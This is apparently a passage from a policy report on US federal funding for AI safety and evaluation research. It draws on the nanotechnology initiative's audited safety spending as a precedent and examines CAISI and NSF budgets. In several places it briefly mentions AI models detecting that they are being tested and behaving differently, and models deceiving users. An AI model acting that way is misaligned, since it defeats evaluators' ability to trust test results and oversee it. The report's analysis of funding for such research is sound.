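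NSF has also eliminated its directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gil on the Hill*. That directorate took part in USGCRP in the 1990s, when research on people was a small share of the program and NSF was its largest funder. Research that depends heavily on one division of an agency can lose its funder in a reorganization.

### The Genesis Mission

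President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The Department of Energy leads it. Its centerpiece is a shared computing platform where scientists can train AI models on government data. AIP noted that the order did not commit any funding, though the chairman of the House Science Committee credited a July 2025 budget law with helping to start the mission.

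Eight months later, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) described commitments from more than 15 agencies. These include datasets and research facilities as well as research awards and calls for proposals, so the $5 billion is not the size of a new research fund.

The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* links the money to 278 projects that the Department of Energy chose from more than 5,000 applications. But AIP reported that the department was providing over $250 million from its own budget for research awards, or about $0.9 million per project and about 5 percent of the announced $5 billion.

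Some of the larger commitments are money that is new to the government. Others are *redirected* money, meaning an agency pays for new research with money it would otherwise have spent on something else. The rest are existing work with a new name.

| Contribution | Announced amount | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy research awards | Over $250 million | Redirected within the department |
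| NSF automated laboratories, with the Astera Institute | $380 million | Mostly redirected |
| NSF data systems and datasets | Up to about $180 million | Redirected, perhaps partly renamed |
| Department of Defense | Over $200 million for 2026 and $1.3 billion for 2027 | Unclear |
| Department of the Interior data and forecasts | No separate figure | Largely renamed |
| Companies and other partners | Over $800 million | New to the government, partly in kind |

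The NSF amounts come from GovConWire, a news site for government contractors. The sums for Energy, NSF and Defense total about $2.3 billion, less than half of the $5 billion. More than half of the $2.3 billion is Defense Department money for a fiscal year that had not begun when the White House made the announcement.

NSF's contribution probably comes from redirected money, since Congress slightly reduced the agency's 2026 budget. Unless a partner or a later appropriation covers the cost, the money for automated laboratories will come from other projects. It is hard to find out which ones. Scientific American reported that lawmakers had asked OSTP's director about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants and "very large discrepancies" between planned and actual spending. These delays make it difficult to trace the money by comparing published budgets, though they don't prove that NSF moved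 it to Genesis.

The Department of the Interior is the clearest example of an agency renaming existing work as a contribution to the Genesis Mission. The White House said the department would "integrate its ongoing data collection efforts" on minerals, water and wildlife. The department's *Interior Highlights Scientific Leadership Supporting the Genesis Mission* lists drought forecasts and river data among its contributions. The department would presumably have produced these without Genesis. The Department of Veterans Affairs is contributing health records it already holds, and NASA decades of data from telescopes and satellites.

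These contributions may still lead to new science. A medical researcher may now be able to use veterans' records with a Department of Energy supercomputer, a combination neither agency could have offered alone. In that case the additional research comes from access, and the dollar value of the old dataset is a poor measure of how much research is added.

The partners' contributions are also hard to add to the rest of the funding because some come as credits. The Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in support from members of a Genesis consortium. Google's share, according to AIP, is $40 million in AI use and cloud computing credits. A credit may be worth its full price to a laboratory that would have bought the service, but much less to one that needs to hire a technician.

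Genesis has some of the advantages that USGCRP had in 1990, including White House support and a lead agency with valuable computers to share. Its first total has the same weakness as USGCRP's, because agencies could count what they already had. As with USGCRP, changes in later years will be better evidence than the first announcement, if agencies keep counting the same way.

The mission does little directly for alignment research. The White House listed 18 challenges for it, from childhood cancer to tracing nuclear materials, and alignment is not among them. Scientists working on these challenges will need to know when a model's answer is wrong, so the mission may lead to some evaluation research. But an agency that wants a new drug has reason to test whether a model predicts how molecules behave, and much less reason to study whether the model acts differently when it detects that it is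 being tested.

### The proposal to give political appointees the final say

Genesis affects which subjects agencies emphasize, while a proposal from OMB would affect the choice of individual grants. On May 29, 2026, OMB and more than 40 agencies published a draft revision of the government-wide grant rules, according to Debevoise's *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration* (2026). It would write a 2025 executive order into regulation. OMB had proposed that the revision take effect on October 1, but it was still only a proposal in early December, according to *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (McLean, 2026).

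Under the draft, each agency head would choose one or more senior political appointees to review every discretionary grant before the agency awards it. Discretionary grants are those an agency can choose whether to make, and they include nearly all research grants. The appointees' test would include whether an award would "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities", as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Outside scientists would still review proposals, but appointees could not routinely defer to their advice. Agencies could also end a grant that no longer served the government's priorities.

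*OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion* quotes OMB's stated aims, which include better "transparency, accountability, and oversight", a clearer legal status for the grant rules, and less paperwork for recipients. The accountability argument has some force, because voters can remove a President whose appointees waste money but not a program officer or a panel of professors. Reviewers may also favor their own fields. An appointee could question a tenth study of a popular subject and ask why nobody was funding a neglected one.

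Critics expect the rule to do more harm than good. Scientific and higher education experts told McLean that it would undercut the peer review system behind American research. Vergano (2026), in *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say*, reported that it would make grant decisions opaque, the opposite of what OMB intends. Song (2026), in *How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out*, described the fears of physicists, including one who had helped discover the Higgs boson in a large international experiment, about limits on international collaboration.

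Others object on legal grounds. In a July 1 letter, Senate Democrats argued that the rule exceeds OMB's authority and weakens Congress's control of spending by letting agencies cancel awards so freely. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that nobody had previously interpreted the laws OMB relies on as letting OMB bind grant recipients. The proposal drew almost half a million public comments, and opponents threatened to sue, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026).

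Neglected questions are more likely to be funded if appointees at different agencies judge ideas independently. In the example with five independent funders, an unusual idea has a 67 percent chance of support. Suppose appointees then reject half of the ideas that reach them. If they decide independently, the chance falls to 41 percent. If they all follow one White House list, with a 50 percent chance of including the idea, it falls to 34 percent. The draft rule's test refers to the President's priorities, so it would push appointees toward following a single list.

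The appointee's review could benefit a subject that the White House favors, such as interpretability. But the review comes at the end of the process, after someone has written a proposal and an agency has decided to consider it, so the appointee has no direct way to create a grant, though stopping one is easy.

OMB's budget fence kept agencies from abandoning research they had agreed to fund, whereas the draft rule's power to end grants would make it easier for them to do so. This matters most for long projects. A six-month test of one chatbot may finish before priorities change, but a study of how several generations of models respond to safety training needs funding for years, possibly under more than one President.

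## What happened to safety research inside the nanotechnology initiative

The nanotechnology initiative is the closest precedent for AI safety research inside a program meant to promote a technology. Its agencies wanted to develop new materials and also had to find out whether those materials were dangerous. Auditors twice reviewed the agencies' safety research project by project, so the evidence is better than what budget tables usually provide.

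### The risks and who paid to study them

A nanometer is a billionth of a meter, and a material built at that scale can behave very differently from larger pieces of the same substance. Some particles are small enough to enter cells, and some may pass from the blood into the brain. Carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders used to strengthen bicycle frames, have harmed rats' lungs. Silver particles in antibacterial socks come out in the wash and may kill the bacteria that treat sewage.

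Existing chemical safety rules were a poor guide to the risks of nanomaterials because a nanomaterial's shape matters as well as its chemistry. Andrew Maynard (2008), a former government scientist, explained this in congressional testimony on *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*. For example, a skillet and a kitchen knife are both mostly iron, but they can injure people in different ways because their shapes differ.

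The initiative had a budget category for research on the environmental, health and safety risks of nanotechnology. The National Academies' *Review of the Federal Strategy for Nanotechnology* gives the estimates for fiscal year 2008.

| Agency | All nanotechnology research, in millions | Safety research, in millions | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | $487.4 | $2.0 | 0.4% |
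| NSF | $388.7 | $29.2 | 7.5% |
| Department of Energy | $251.4 | $3.0 | 1.2% |
| NIH | $225.8 | $7.7 | 3.4% |
| NIST | $88.7 | $0.8 | 0.9% |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | $10.2 | $9.6 | 94% |
| National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) | $6.0 | $6.0 | 100% |
| All others | $33.0 | $0.3 | 0.9% |
| **Total** | **$1,491.2** | **$58.6** | **3.9%** |

The Departments of Defense and Energy had half of the nanotechnology money and paid for about 9 percent of the safety research. EPA and NIOSH, which exist to protect the public and workers, spent nearly all of their share on safety, but together they had only 1 percent of the money. The five-agency model predicts roughly this pattern when each agency considers only its own mission. NSF, with its broad mission, paid for half of the safety research.

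### What auditors found in the 2006 projects

GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008) examined fiscal year 2006, when agencies reported $37.7 million of safety research, or 3 percent of the initiative's $1.3 billion. It reviewed all 119 projects at EPA, NIH, NIOSH, NIST and NSF, which accounted for 96 percent of the reported safety money.

The auditors applied the initiative's own definition of safety research, which required a project's primary purpose to be understanding and addressing the risks of nanotechnology. Members of the audit team separately read project abstracts, grant applications and other documents. They discussed doubtful projects with agency officials and changed their judgment when the officials could support the agency's classification. Because the agencies had a chance to defend their classifications, the auditors probably did not reject many projects unfairly.

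Twenty-two of the 119 projects were not mainly about risk. They cost $6.5 million, or about 18 percent of the five agencies' total, which GAO rounds to 20 percent in its summary. NSF had funded 20 of them and NIOSH the other two. Many used nanotechnology to solve an environmental problem, for example by filtering water or cleaning up polluted soil. NIOSH's projects included sensors to detect toxic gases in workplaces. Such research may make people safer, but it doesn't help determine whether nanotechnology itself is dangerous.

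The main cause was a change in reporting categories. Until 2004, agencies could report this work under "nanoscale processes for environmental improvement". The categories introduced for 2005 had no place for it, so program managers, with no intent to mislead, put it under safety as the closest match.

OMB was unlikely to notice, because its analysts reviewed each agency's totals, not individual projects. Neither OMB nor the initiative's coordinating committee told agencies how to divide the cost of a project that fit several categories. Of the five agencies, only NSF divided any such costs.

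The official safety total also left out some relevant research. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no research budget for nanotechnology, but between 2004 and 2007 it used operating funds for 15 projects on health risks. One looked at whether titanium dioxide particles in sunscreen pass through the skin. NIH's work on using nanoparticles to deliver drugs also produced toxicity data.

GAO then sorted the 97 projects about risk by the questions they addressed. The initiative's safety working group had published 25 priority research needs in August 2007, and six of them had no project. Three of the six were about exposure: which people and places come into contact with nanomaterials, how much reaches the public from factories and products, and whether exposed people become ill. By contrast, 19 projects studied how nanomaterials interact with cells and tissues.

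The agencies had funded these projects before the list existed, so the gaps reflect what agencies chose when nobody was looking at the whole portfolio, rather than a decision to ignore the list. Laboratory biology suited NIH and NSF, whose grants go largely to laboratory scientists. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had an obvious interest in the materials that products release, but it had no research budget for nanotechnology.

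GAO's only recommendation was that OSTP give agencies better guidance on what to report as safety research. OSTP generally agreed with the findings and promised to review how agencies were responding to the existing guidance. By February 2012, it had issued no new guidance, and GAO eventually marked the recommendation "Closed – Not Implemented". The reform would have required only a few pages of instructions and no money from Congress.

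### An independent recount

The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which the Wilson Center and the Pew Charitable Trusts set up in 2005, had been disputing the government's figures for some time. According to Pew, the project estimated that agencies spent only about $11 million on highly relevant safety research in 2005. *Nanotech risk research needs strategy money*, in Physics Today, reported that the head of the initiative's coordination office put the figure at $35 million.

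The project then counted the 2006 spending again, starting with the 246 research projects listed in the government's first strategy for nanotechnology safety research, from February 2008. The list gave no budgets and did not show how relevant each project was. Maynard, the project's chief science adviser, and his colleagues found the budgets in public sources and used the abstracts to sort the research into four levels of relevance. A toxicity study of a specific nanomaterial counted as highly relevant, while a new therapy that also happened to produce some data on hazards had "some" relevance. They put the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, with an annual budget of almost $29 million, in the lowest group.

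Only 62 of the 246 projects were highly relevant, with a combined budget of $12.8 million. *Europe Spends Nearly Twice as Much as U.S. on Nanotech Risk Research*, the project's press release, contrasted this with the official figure of $37.7 million. But the result depended heavily on the project's cutoff for "highly relevant" and on which list it used.

| Count of 2006 safety spending | What it includes | Amount |
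|---|---|---|
| Government's 2008 strategy | Research with some bearing on safety | $68 million |
| Initiative's annual total | Projects that agencies considered mainly about risk | $37.7 million |
| GAO | Projects at five agencies that auditors considered mainly about risk | $30.5 million |
| Recount of the government's list | Highly relevant projects | $12.8 million |
| Same list | Highly or substantially relevant projects | $28.9 million |
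| Recount using the project's own, longer list | Highly relevant projects | $20.4 million |
| Same list | Highly or substantially relevant projects | $37.8 million |

The last figure is almost identical to the official total. The strictest figure may be too low, because Maynard's list has no budgets for the four NIST projects listed as highly relevant, whereas GAO credited NIST with $2.4 million of genuine safety research.

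European governments spent an estimated $23.6 million on highly relevant research, nearly twice the US figure of $12.8 million. The gap shrinks to about 16 percent when the project's longer American list is used.

The recount raises more concern about coordination, because the project found $7.6 million of highly relevant research missing from the government's own list. Maynard argued that no total should be trusted without public data on each funded project, and the range of totals, from $12.8 million to $68 million, supports that view.

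### The conflict between promotion and risk research

Critics objected to the accounting, but more fundamentally to the nanotechnology initiative's conflicting roles. Congress and the White House wanted it to bring new products to market quickly, while it also coordinated safety research that might discourage people from buying them.

A program manager with $2 million left might have to choose between developing a better battery material and studying whether the current one damages workers' lungs. Even an honest manager might choose the battery, because it could produce a success to show Congress, while the lung study could at best find no harm and at worst set back the whole field.

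The Environmental Defense Fund (2008) saw this conflict in the government's first safety strategy. In its reading, the initiative was willing to leave gaps in risk research if filling them would take money from research meant to advance nanotechnology. Maynard, who had helped lead the initiative's safety working group when he was at NIOSH, told Congress that safe nanotechnology would not emerge "if the promoters of the technology are calling all the shots".

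The National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, reviewed the same strategy in December 2008. It noted that the working group had no budget and no authority over agencies, and found that the strategy lacked clear goals and a plan for reaching them. According to the review, agencies might have a "vested interest" in defending their current work, and the strategy read like a "laundry list" of projects that some agencies had made to look relevant. Margaret Glass of the Association of Science-Technology Centers quoted the council committee's conclusion that "a truly national strategy cannot be developed" within the initiative's limits.

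The government replied within a month. The National Nanotechnology Coordination Office's *NNI Response to the National Research Council Review* (2009) made several specific objections:

- The strategy was a general description of how agencies would work together, so the council was wrong to judge it as a detailed plan.
- The working group had published its research needs in 2006 and 2007, before it had data on the 2006 projects, so existing projects could not have determined the priorities.
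- Officials had held public meetings and invited comments, contrary to the council's claim that they had worked in a "federal vacuum".
- Only a small part of the budget of many medical projects, the part for work such as toxicity testing, counted toward the safety total.

The second and third objections are fair corrections, although officials can favor their existing programs even before anyone has listed them. The first supports much of the council's case, because if the strategy was never meant to be a plan for who would do what by when, the country still needed one.

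The coordination office argued that FDA would be unlikely to approve a nanotechnology drug without the kind of testing done in the medical projects. This objection shows that the research was relevant to safety. But if the office was right, drug developers would have had to do the tests even without the initiative, which weakens any claim that the initiative led to additional safety research.

The response did not directly address the conflict of interest. It said that the director of OSTP was ultimately responsible for all nanotechnology research, including safety research. But the critics were worried about making one official responsible for both safety research and the rest.

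One good argument for keeping the two kinds of research together is that scientists who make a new material know how it behaves and can supply samples to toxicologists. GAO also found that regulators in the working group learned about research early enough to influence it. Some environmental and industry groups wanted the initiative to have its own safety budget and the power to direct agencies, but GAO thought this would be hard to achieve given how Congress funds research. Most officials GAO interviewed preferred to work by consensus.

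The evidence supports the critics' point about authority more strongly than their point about bias. The initiative could not make the Department of Defense spend more on toxicology. Neither GAO nor Maynard reported that an agency had avoided a study for fear of the answer, and the miscounted projects had a more ordinary explanation. But that kind of bias would be hard to detect, because an unfunded study leaves no grant file for an auditor to read.

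The National Research Council repeated its objection in its own research strategy in 2012. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the council found that the initiative's lack of authority over budgets and management made it hard to hold anyone accountable for carrying out a strategy. According to Widener Law, the council wanted safety research to be managed by a body with that authority, which might not be the initiative. A separate body would reduce the conflict over which questions to ask but would still need funding.

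### The 2011 strategy and the second audit

The government did make improvements. In February 2009, the coordination office promised a clear implementation plan in its *Statement in Response to NRC Report* (2009). OSTP later named a coordinator for safety research. The National Research Council's *A Research Strategy for Environmental, Health, and Safety Aspects of Engineered Nanomaterials* (2012) credited the coordinator with bringing leadership and "a measure of accountability". In October 2011, the initiative replaced its 2008 strategy with a new one that included criteria for choosing which materials to study first, such as how likely people are to come into contact with them.

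GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012) surveyed people outside the federal government who knew the field. Of the 98 who rated the new strategy, 79 thought it somewhat or very effective at addressing research needs, compared with just over half for the old one. The sample was not representative, and some people may have rated a draft rather than the final version. One respondent said the strategy would work only if somebody carried it out, and doubted that voluntary action by the agencies would be enough.

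GAO also repeated its audit. Reported safety spending had risen from $38 million in 2006 to $90 million in 2010, or from 3 to about 5 percent of all nanotechnology research. Two analysts separately reviewed the 236 safety projects that seven agencies reported for 2010. They could not tell whether 43 of these (18 percent), which had cost $15.5 million, were mainly about risk. GAO was more cautious than in 2008, when it said outright that 22 projects did not belong.

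The causes of the inconsistent counts had hardly changed. NSF told GAO that it reported projects with some relevance to safety, even if safety was not their main subject. NIOSH and FDA counted all their nanotechnology research because they considered safety their mission, so NIOSH's total could include a project that used nanotechnology to solve a workplace problem. NIH searched more than 50,000 records for keywords and missed at least one relevant study.

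Some cases were hard to classify under any rule. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services noted that regulators have to weigh a drug's safety against its effectiveness. A single experiment may study both, which would make it hard for an auditor to separate the safety research.

GAO repeated its 2008 recommendation and added two more. It wanted OSTP to have agencies set performance measures with targets and deadlines, and to have them estimate what it would cost to meet the research needs. An official had told GAO that the initiative did not estimate costs because it had no control over the agencies' money.

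The National Research Council published a follow-up book, *Research Progress on Environmental, Health, and Safety Aspects of Engineered Nanomaterials*, in 2013. In June 2016, an official told GAO that the initiative had no cost estimates and no public performance measures with targets and deadlines, apart from information in two planning documents. GAO closed both recommendations as not implemented.

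### How much safety research the initiative added

The two audits are a better test of growth than the official totals because GAO removed the doubtful projects each time. Five agencies appear in both audits.

| Safety research that passed GAO's review, in millions | 2006 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | $14.7 | $17.1 |
| NIH | $5.6 | $26.4 |
| NIOSH | $4.2 | $9.7 |
| EPA | $3.6 | $16.9 |
| NIST | $2.4 | $1.6 |
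| **Total** | **$30.5** | **$71.7** |

NIH's 2010 figure includes about $8 million in temporary money from the 2009 economic stimulus law. Without that money, and adjusted for inflation, the total still rose by roughly 80 percent in four years. Relabeling exaggerated the total in both years but does not explain the increase, which was real growth in research on risks.

It is much less certain that the initiative caused the growth. White House memoranda had asked agencies since 2004 to give safety research high priority, and Congress, scientists and environmental groups were pressing for more. NIH and EPA accounted for more than four-fifths of the increase, and both had their own reasons to study health and pollution. European governments also funded such research without belonging to the initiative. The initiative did publish a total that its critics could attack, which may have helped their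 campaign.

Safety grew as a share of all nanotechnology research, so money did move from one topic to another. There is less evidence that it moved toward the most important safety questions. GAO found that of the 193 projects from 2010 that were clearly about risk, 70 studied carbon nanotubes, 60 nanosilver and 48 titanium dioxide, with some covering more than one. These were reasonable choices because manufacturers already used all three, but the agencies made them before the initiative had criteria for ranking materials.

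Small joint projects provide the best evidence that a neglected question got a funder. The Consumer Product Safety Commission wanted to know whether titanium dioxide particles from spray cans damage the lungs. It supplied the product and paid NIOSH to build the test equipment, and NIOSH provided the scientists. Commission officials said the working group's meetings helped them find agencies with the right expertise. GAO counted 43 formal collaborations on safety between February 2008 and October 2011, 24 of which involved only federal agencies.

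Some of these projects would probably have happened anyway. NIH officials said their work with NIST on standard samples of nanoparticles might not have happened "as readily" without the meetings, which suggests coordination made it faster or easier. Nobody published a later count of projects for each of the 25 research needs, so the public can't tell whether the six needs that had no projects ever got one.

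Safety's share of the money is hard to track to the present because the categories changed again, from eight in 2010 to five in the supplement for fiscal year 2026. Safety research now falls under "responsible development", which also covers ethical and social questions, so that category's share can't be compared with the earlier 5 percent. If safety research alone still received 5 percent of the $1.45 billion request, it would get about $73 million, less than in 2010 even before adjusting for inflation.

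### Where the comparison with AI holds

The mistake GAO found most often would be easy to repeat with AI. An agency asked to report its "AI safety" spending could count a project that uses AI to find faults in bridges or detect cyberattacks, just as NSF counted water filters.

AI safety research also faces a similar conflict of interest. The White House's AI Action Plan is meant to speed up the development and use of AI, and it also assigns agencies research on interpretability and control. Officials who want to show that agencies are adopting AI quickly have little reason to look for evidence that adoption should slow down.

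EPA and NIOSH wanted research on nanotechnology's dangers because they had to protect people from pollution and unsafe workplaces. AI may be in a worse position in this respect, because no federal agency has a comparable duty to protect the public from AI systems in general. The nearest equivalent is NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce, which promotes American industry.

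### Where the comparison fails

Companies did little of the safety research in nanotechnology. Representatives of a trade association and an advocacy group told GAO that this research was hard to fund inside companies because it brought in no revenue. The largest AI developers, by contrast, have their own safety teams and publish some of their work. They have a commercial reason to do this research, since customers don't want a system that ignores instructions or invents facts.

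A low federal total is therefore weaker evidence of neglect in AI than it was in nanotechnology. Before an agency funds a question, it needs to know whether companies are already working on it, and they may not publish everything they do. Companies also control the most capable models, so a university team with a generous grant may still be unable to examine the system it most wants to study. In nanotechnology, a toxicologist could often buy the material or a product that contained it.

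There is still a case for public funding when companies do their own research. Maynard argued in 2008 that many questions about nanotechnology were too general for industry to answer alone, and that the public might not trust industry's answers. Both points apply to AI. A developer has good reason to fix a fault in its own model, but less reason to pay for a test that would help its competitors or cast doubt on its earlier safety claims. Companies also face the conflict between promotion and risk research, because the people who choose which risks to study work for a business that sells the model.

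AI products also change faster than nanomaterials did. The nanotechnology working group published its first list of research needs in September 2006, its priorities in August 2007, its first strategy in February 2008 and a revised strategy in October 2011. Each GAO audit came out about two years after the spending it examined. That pace was slow but tolerable for titanium dioxide, which was still in sunscreen when the studies were finished. AI developers release new models several times a year, so a model could easily be replaced before a three-year grant to test it ends.

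Nanotechnology had a milder version of this problem. GAO warned that a toxicity study of a nanomaterial might not apply to the same material made in a different way. In both fields, research on why a hazard arises is likely to stay useful longer than a test of one product. For AI, this favors grants for methods that work on many models and means that tests of a particular model need funding within weeks.

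An AI model may detect that it is being tested and change its behavior, which a carbon nanotube cannot do. Laboratories can use a standard sample of nanoparticles from NIST for years, but a standard AI test can lose its value soon after publication because developers may train their models on the questions.

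## What each agency pays for in AI safety and evaluation

GAO measured safety research in nanotechnology by reading about each project, but no comparable official count exists for AI. An estimate has to start from agency budgets, the duties Congress and the White House assign, and the few programs agencies openly describe as safety research.

### Where safety falls in the AI budget

The President requested $1,834 million for core AI research in 2026, 22 percent less than the estimate for 2025. The National Science and Technology Council breaks the request down by agency but gives no amounts for its six focus areas within AI, so safety has no budget line. The closest area, "security and resilience of AI systems", covers research on both steering a model's behavior and stopping attackers who use AI to break into computers, so even a figure for that area would not show how much agencies spend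 on alignment.

Agencies have no reason to divide the request equally among the six areas. An equal split would give each area $306 million.

Outside the AI category, the council mostly uses "safety" for machines that could physically hurt someone. Its robotics category, with a request of $278.7 million, includes physical safety standards for robots that work next to people. A smaller category, for networked machines such as medical devices and power systems, includes "assured autonomy", which means good evidence that a self-directing machine will stay within safe limits. Some of these methods may carry over to other AI systems, but research on keeping a robot arm away from a factory worker does little to establish whether a chatbot deceives its users.

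The Departments of Defense and Energy and NSF account for about three-quarters of the core AI request.

| Agency | Core AI, 2026 request | Share | Safety questions closest to its mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense, including DARPA | $582.1 million | 32% | Does a military system work under attack? |
| NSF | $412.0 million | 22% | Whatever scientists propose and reviewers support |
| Energy, including nuclear security | $395.6 million | 22% | Can a model help someone build a nuclear weapon? |
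| NIH | $171.9 million | 9% | Is a medical model accurate? |
| NIST | $47.8 million | 3% | How can anyone measure what a model does? |
| Food and Drug Administration | $36.4 million | 2% | Is an AI medical device safe for patients? |
| Homeland Security | $8.7 million | 0.5% | Can AI help attack or defend computer networks? |
| Transportation | $3.0 million | 0.2% | Is AI reliable in aircraft, on roads and on railways? |
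| All others | $176.5 million | 10% | Varies |

### What Congress gives CAISI

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal body most clearly devoted to evaluating AI. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shifted its mandate toward national security risks and foreign AI, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants more funding for the center.

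CAISI's budget is a small part of what NIST spends on AI. The instructions that accompanied the 2026 spending law give NIST "no less than $55,000,000" for AI research and measurement, including "up to $10,000,000" to expand that work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. Congress set a minimum for NIST's AI research as a whole but only a maximum for CAISI's share, so that share is not guaranteed.

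NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* has slightly higher figures for 2026 and the President's request for 2027.

| | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| All NIST research on AI | $56 million | $73 million |
| CAISI | $11 million | $27 million |
| NIST's other AI research | $45 million | $46 million |

Nearly all of the proposed increase would go to CAISI. Funding for the rest of NIST's AI work, which includes guidelines, benchmarks and general measurement research, would barely keep up with inflation. NIST's total budget would fall by more than half, though, so AI is still a priority in the request.

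CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps agencies pay for new technology. The loan, which the government made before it renamed the center, was for work on managing AI risks and testing models that have both civilian and military uses. IFP estimates the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including part of the loan, which it spreads over 2025 and 2026.

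An agency's appropriation can exceed what it commits to research that year. NIST had $51.0 million for AI in 2025 but committed $38.2 million. It had 81 AI positions and the equivalent of 67 full-time employees. It planned to commit $70.0 million in 2026, partly with money left over from 2025. More funding may therefore take a while to produce more research, especially if NIST has trouble hiring.

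### What CAISI does with the money

The 2027 request would add about $16 million to CAISI's budget. NIST would use $11 million of it to quickly test new American and foreign models for capabilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. The other $5 million would pay for research on the most advanced models and for publishing evaluations, while "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

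These choices reflect the interests of the Commerce Department and the administration. NIST's priorities for the new money include cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, Chinese models, and how fast AI is progressing at home and abroad. NIST justifies the spending partly as a way to achieve American dominance over foreign competitors. A test for hidden political bias in a Chinese model is easier to justify on these grounds than research on whether American models behave differently when they detect a test, although a laboratory could use some of the same methods for both.

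Most of the increase would stay inside the government. The request would create 34 positions, including five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive cyber operations. It includes about $3 million for research contracts and only $0.8 million for grants and similar payments. CAISI therefore mainly does its own testing, and a university scientist with a new idea about alignment could expect little funding from it.

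NIST proposes to measure the center's performance by the number of reports it publishes on its rapid tests of advanced models.

| Reports per year | 2027 | 2028 | 2029–2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the increase | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Without it | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Such a target is easy to check, but it favors running tests over finding out whether they are any good. Suppose a CAISI scientist spends a year showing that a popular deception test gives misleading results. That work could improve every later evaluation, but it wouldn't count toward the target unless it led to another report on a model. A manager who was one report short in September would have reason to assign the scientist to something else.

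### How much a full evaluation center would cost

IFP, a think tank, estimated what CAISI would need to do everything the AI Action Plan assigns to it. It talked to people at leading evaluation organizations and compared its figures with staffing at similar bodies. It estimated that a limited center would cost $26 million a year, close to the 2027 request, and a fully equipped one would cost $84 million.

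For the equipped center, IFP allows $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards. Running evaluations and following developments in AI would cost another $13.7 million. Sharing results, working with companies and helping to set international standards would cost $10.2 million, and bringing technical experts into government would cost $3.5 million. These items total $52 million, and the rest of the budget would cover computing, contracts, managers and support staff.

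IFP bases its estimate on one salary for everybody, which it acknowledges is too high for administrators and too low for senior scientists. It also assumes that most tests can run for many years before they need a major update, which seems optimistic given how quickly an AI test can lose its value. If CAISI had to replace its tests every year or two, $84 million might not be enough.

The limited center would run basic tests for weapons risks, cyberattacks, and propaganda or hidden weaknesses in Chinese models, but it would lack the staff to work with DARPA on interpretability and control. IFP says that designing tests for hidden flaws and resistance to attack is an open research problem, and that CAISI could use many more people to work on it. IFP kept its staffing estimate low because researchers outside the government could do much of this work, though they would still need funding.

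IFP bases its case for urgency on the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. Weeks after Mythos came out, the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to it. More money for CAISI would not automatically have solved this, because the agency needed the developer's permission as well as people who could run tests.

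In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organizations urged House appropriators to raise funding for both NIST's AI work and CAISI, but did not name an amount. The signers included universities, AI safety groups and the software company Workday.

Congress is also considering whether to make the center permanent by law. The House Science Committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill that would do this and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032, $7 million less than the President requested for 2027. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The committee put off possible changes to the authorized amount.

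According to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, the center would evaluate risks to national and economic security. Companies' cooperation would remain voluntary, so a developer that disliked the center's results could withdraw access to its model, even if the center had a permanent mandate and a larger budget.

Funding for 2027 was still unsettled in early December 2026. A stopgap law was due to expire on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The $27 million for CAISI remains a request until Congress passes a full-year bill.

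### Safety research at NSF

NSF can pay for alignment research without showing that it helps with weapons, trade or medicine. Its most direct effort to do so is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a program it announced in 2023 with Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The partners planned to spend $20 million over two years on university research into AI systems that people could be highly confident were safe. NSF awarded $10.9 million in the first round, in 2023, and planned a second round for 2024.

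The program covered questions that few agencies would fund for their own purposes. One was how to inspect a model's internal logic for behavior that ordinary testing would miss. Testers can't ask a model every possible question, so it might pass thousands of tests and still misbehave in a situation nobody thought of. Examining how the model reaches its answers might reveal the problem earlier.

The program's budget of about $10 million a year was equal to less than 2 percent of NSF's core AI spending in 2024. Still, it is a good example of a funder using its own money to help create a program on a neglected subject. It is hard to know how much of the research would have happened anyway. NSF might have funded some of the same scientists through its general AI programs, but they would have had to compete with proposals to make AI more capable. The original call provided for only two rounds,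 though grants from them may still be supporting research.

NSF also funds safety research under other names. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace among the agency-wide investments, and a study of how attackers corrupt an AI model could fit there. NSF and NIST also jointly fund an institute on trustworthy AI. Only a search of individual grants could establish how much of this research is about alignment.

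The 2027 request could make unusual research much harder to fund. It includes $655.2 million for AI but would cut NSF's total budget by more than half. According to the House Science Committee, NSF expects that it would fund 7 percent of proposals, down from 18 percent. Reviewers would turn down many good proposals, and an idea that one of them found strange would have little chance. Congress rejected a similar cut for 2026, so this may not happen.

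### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

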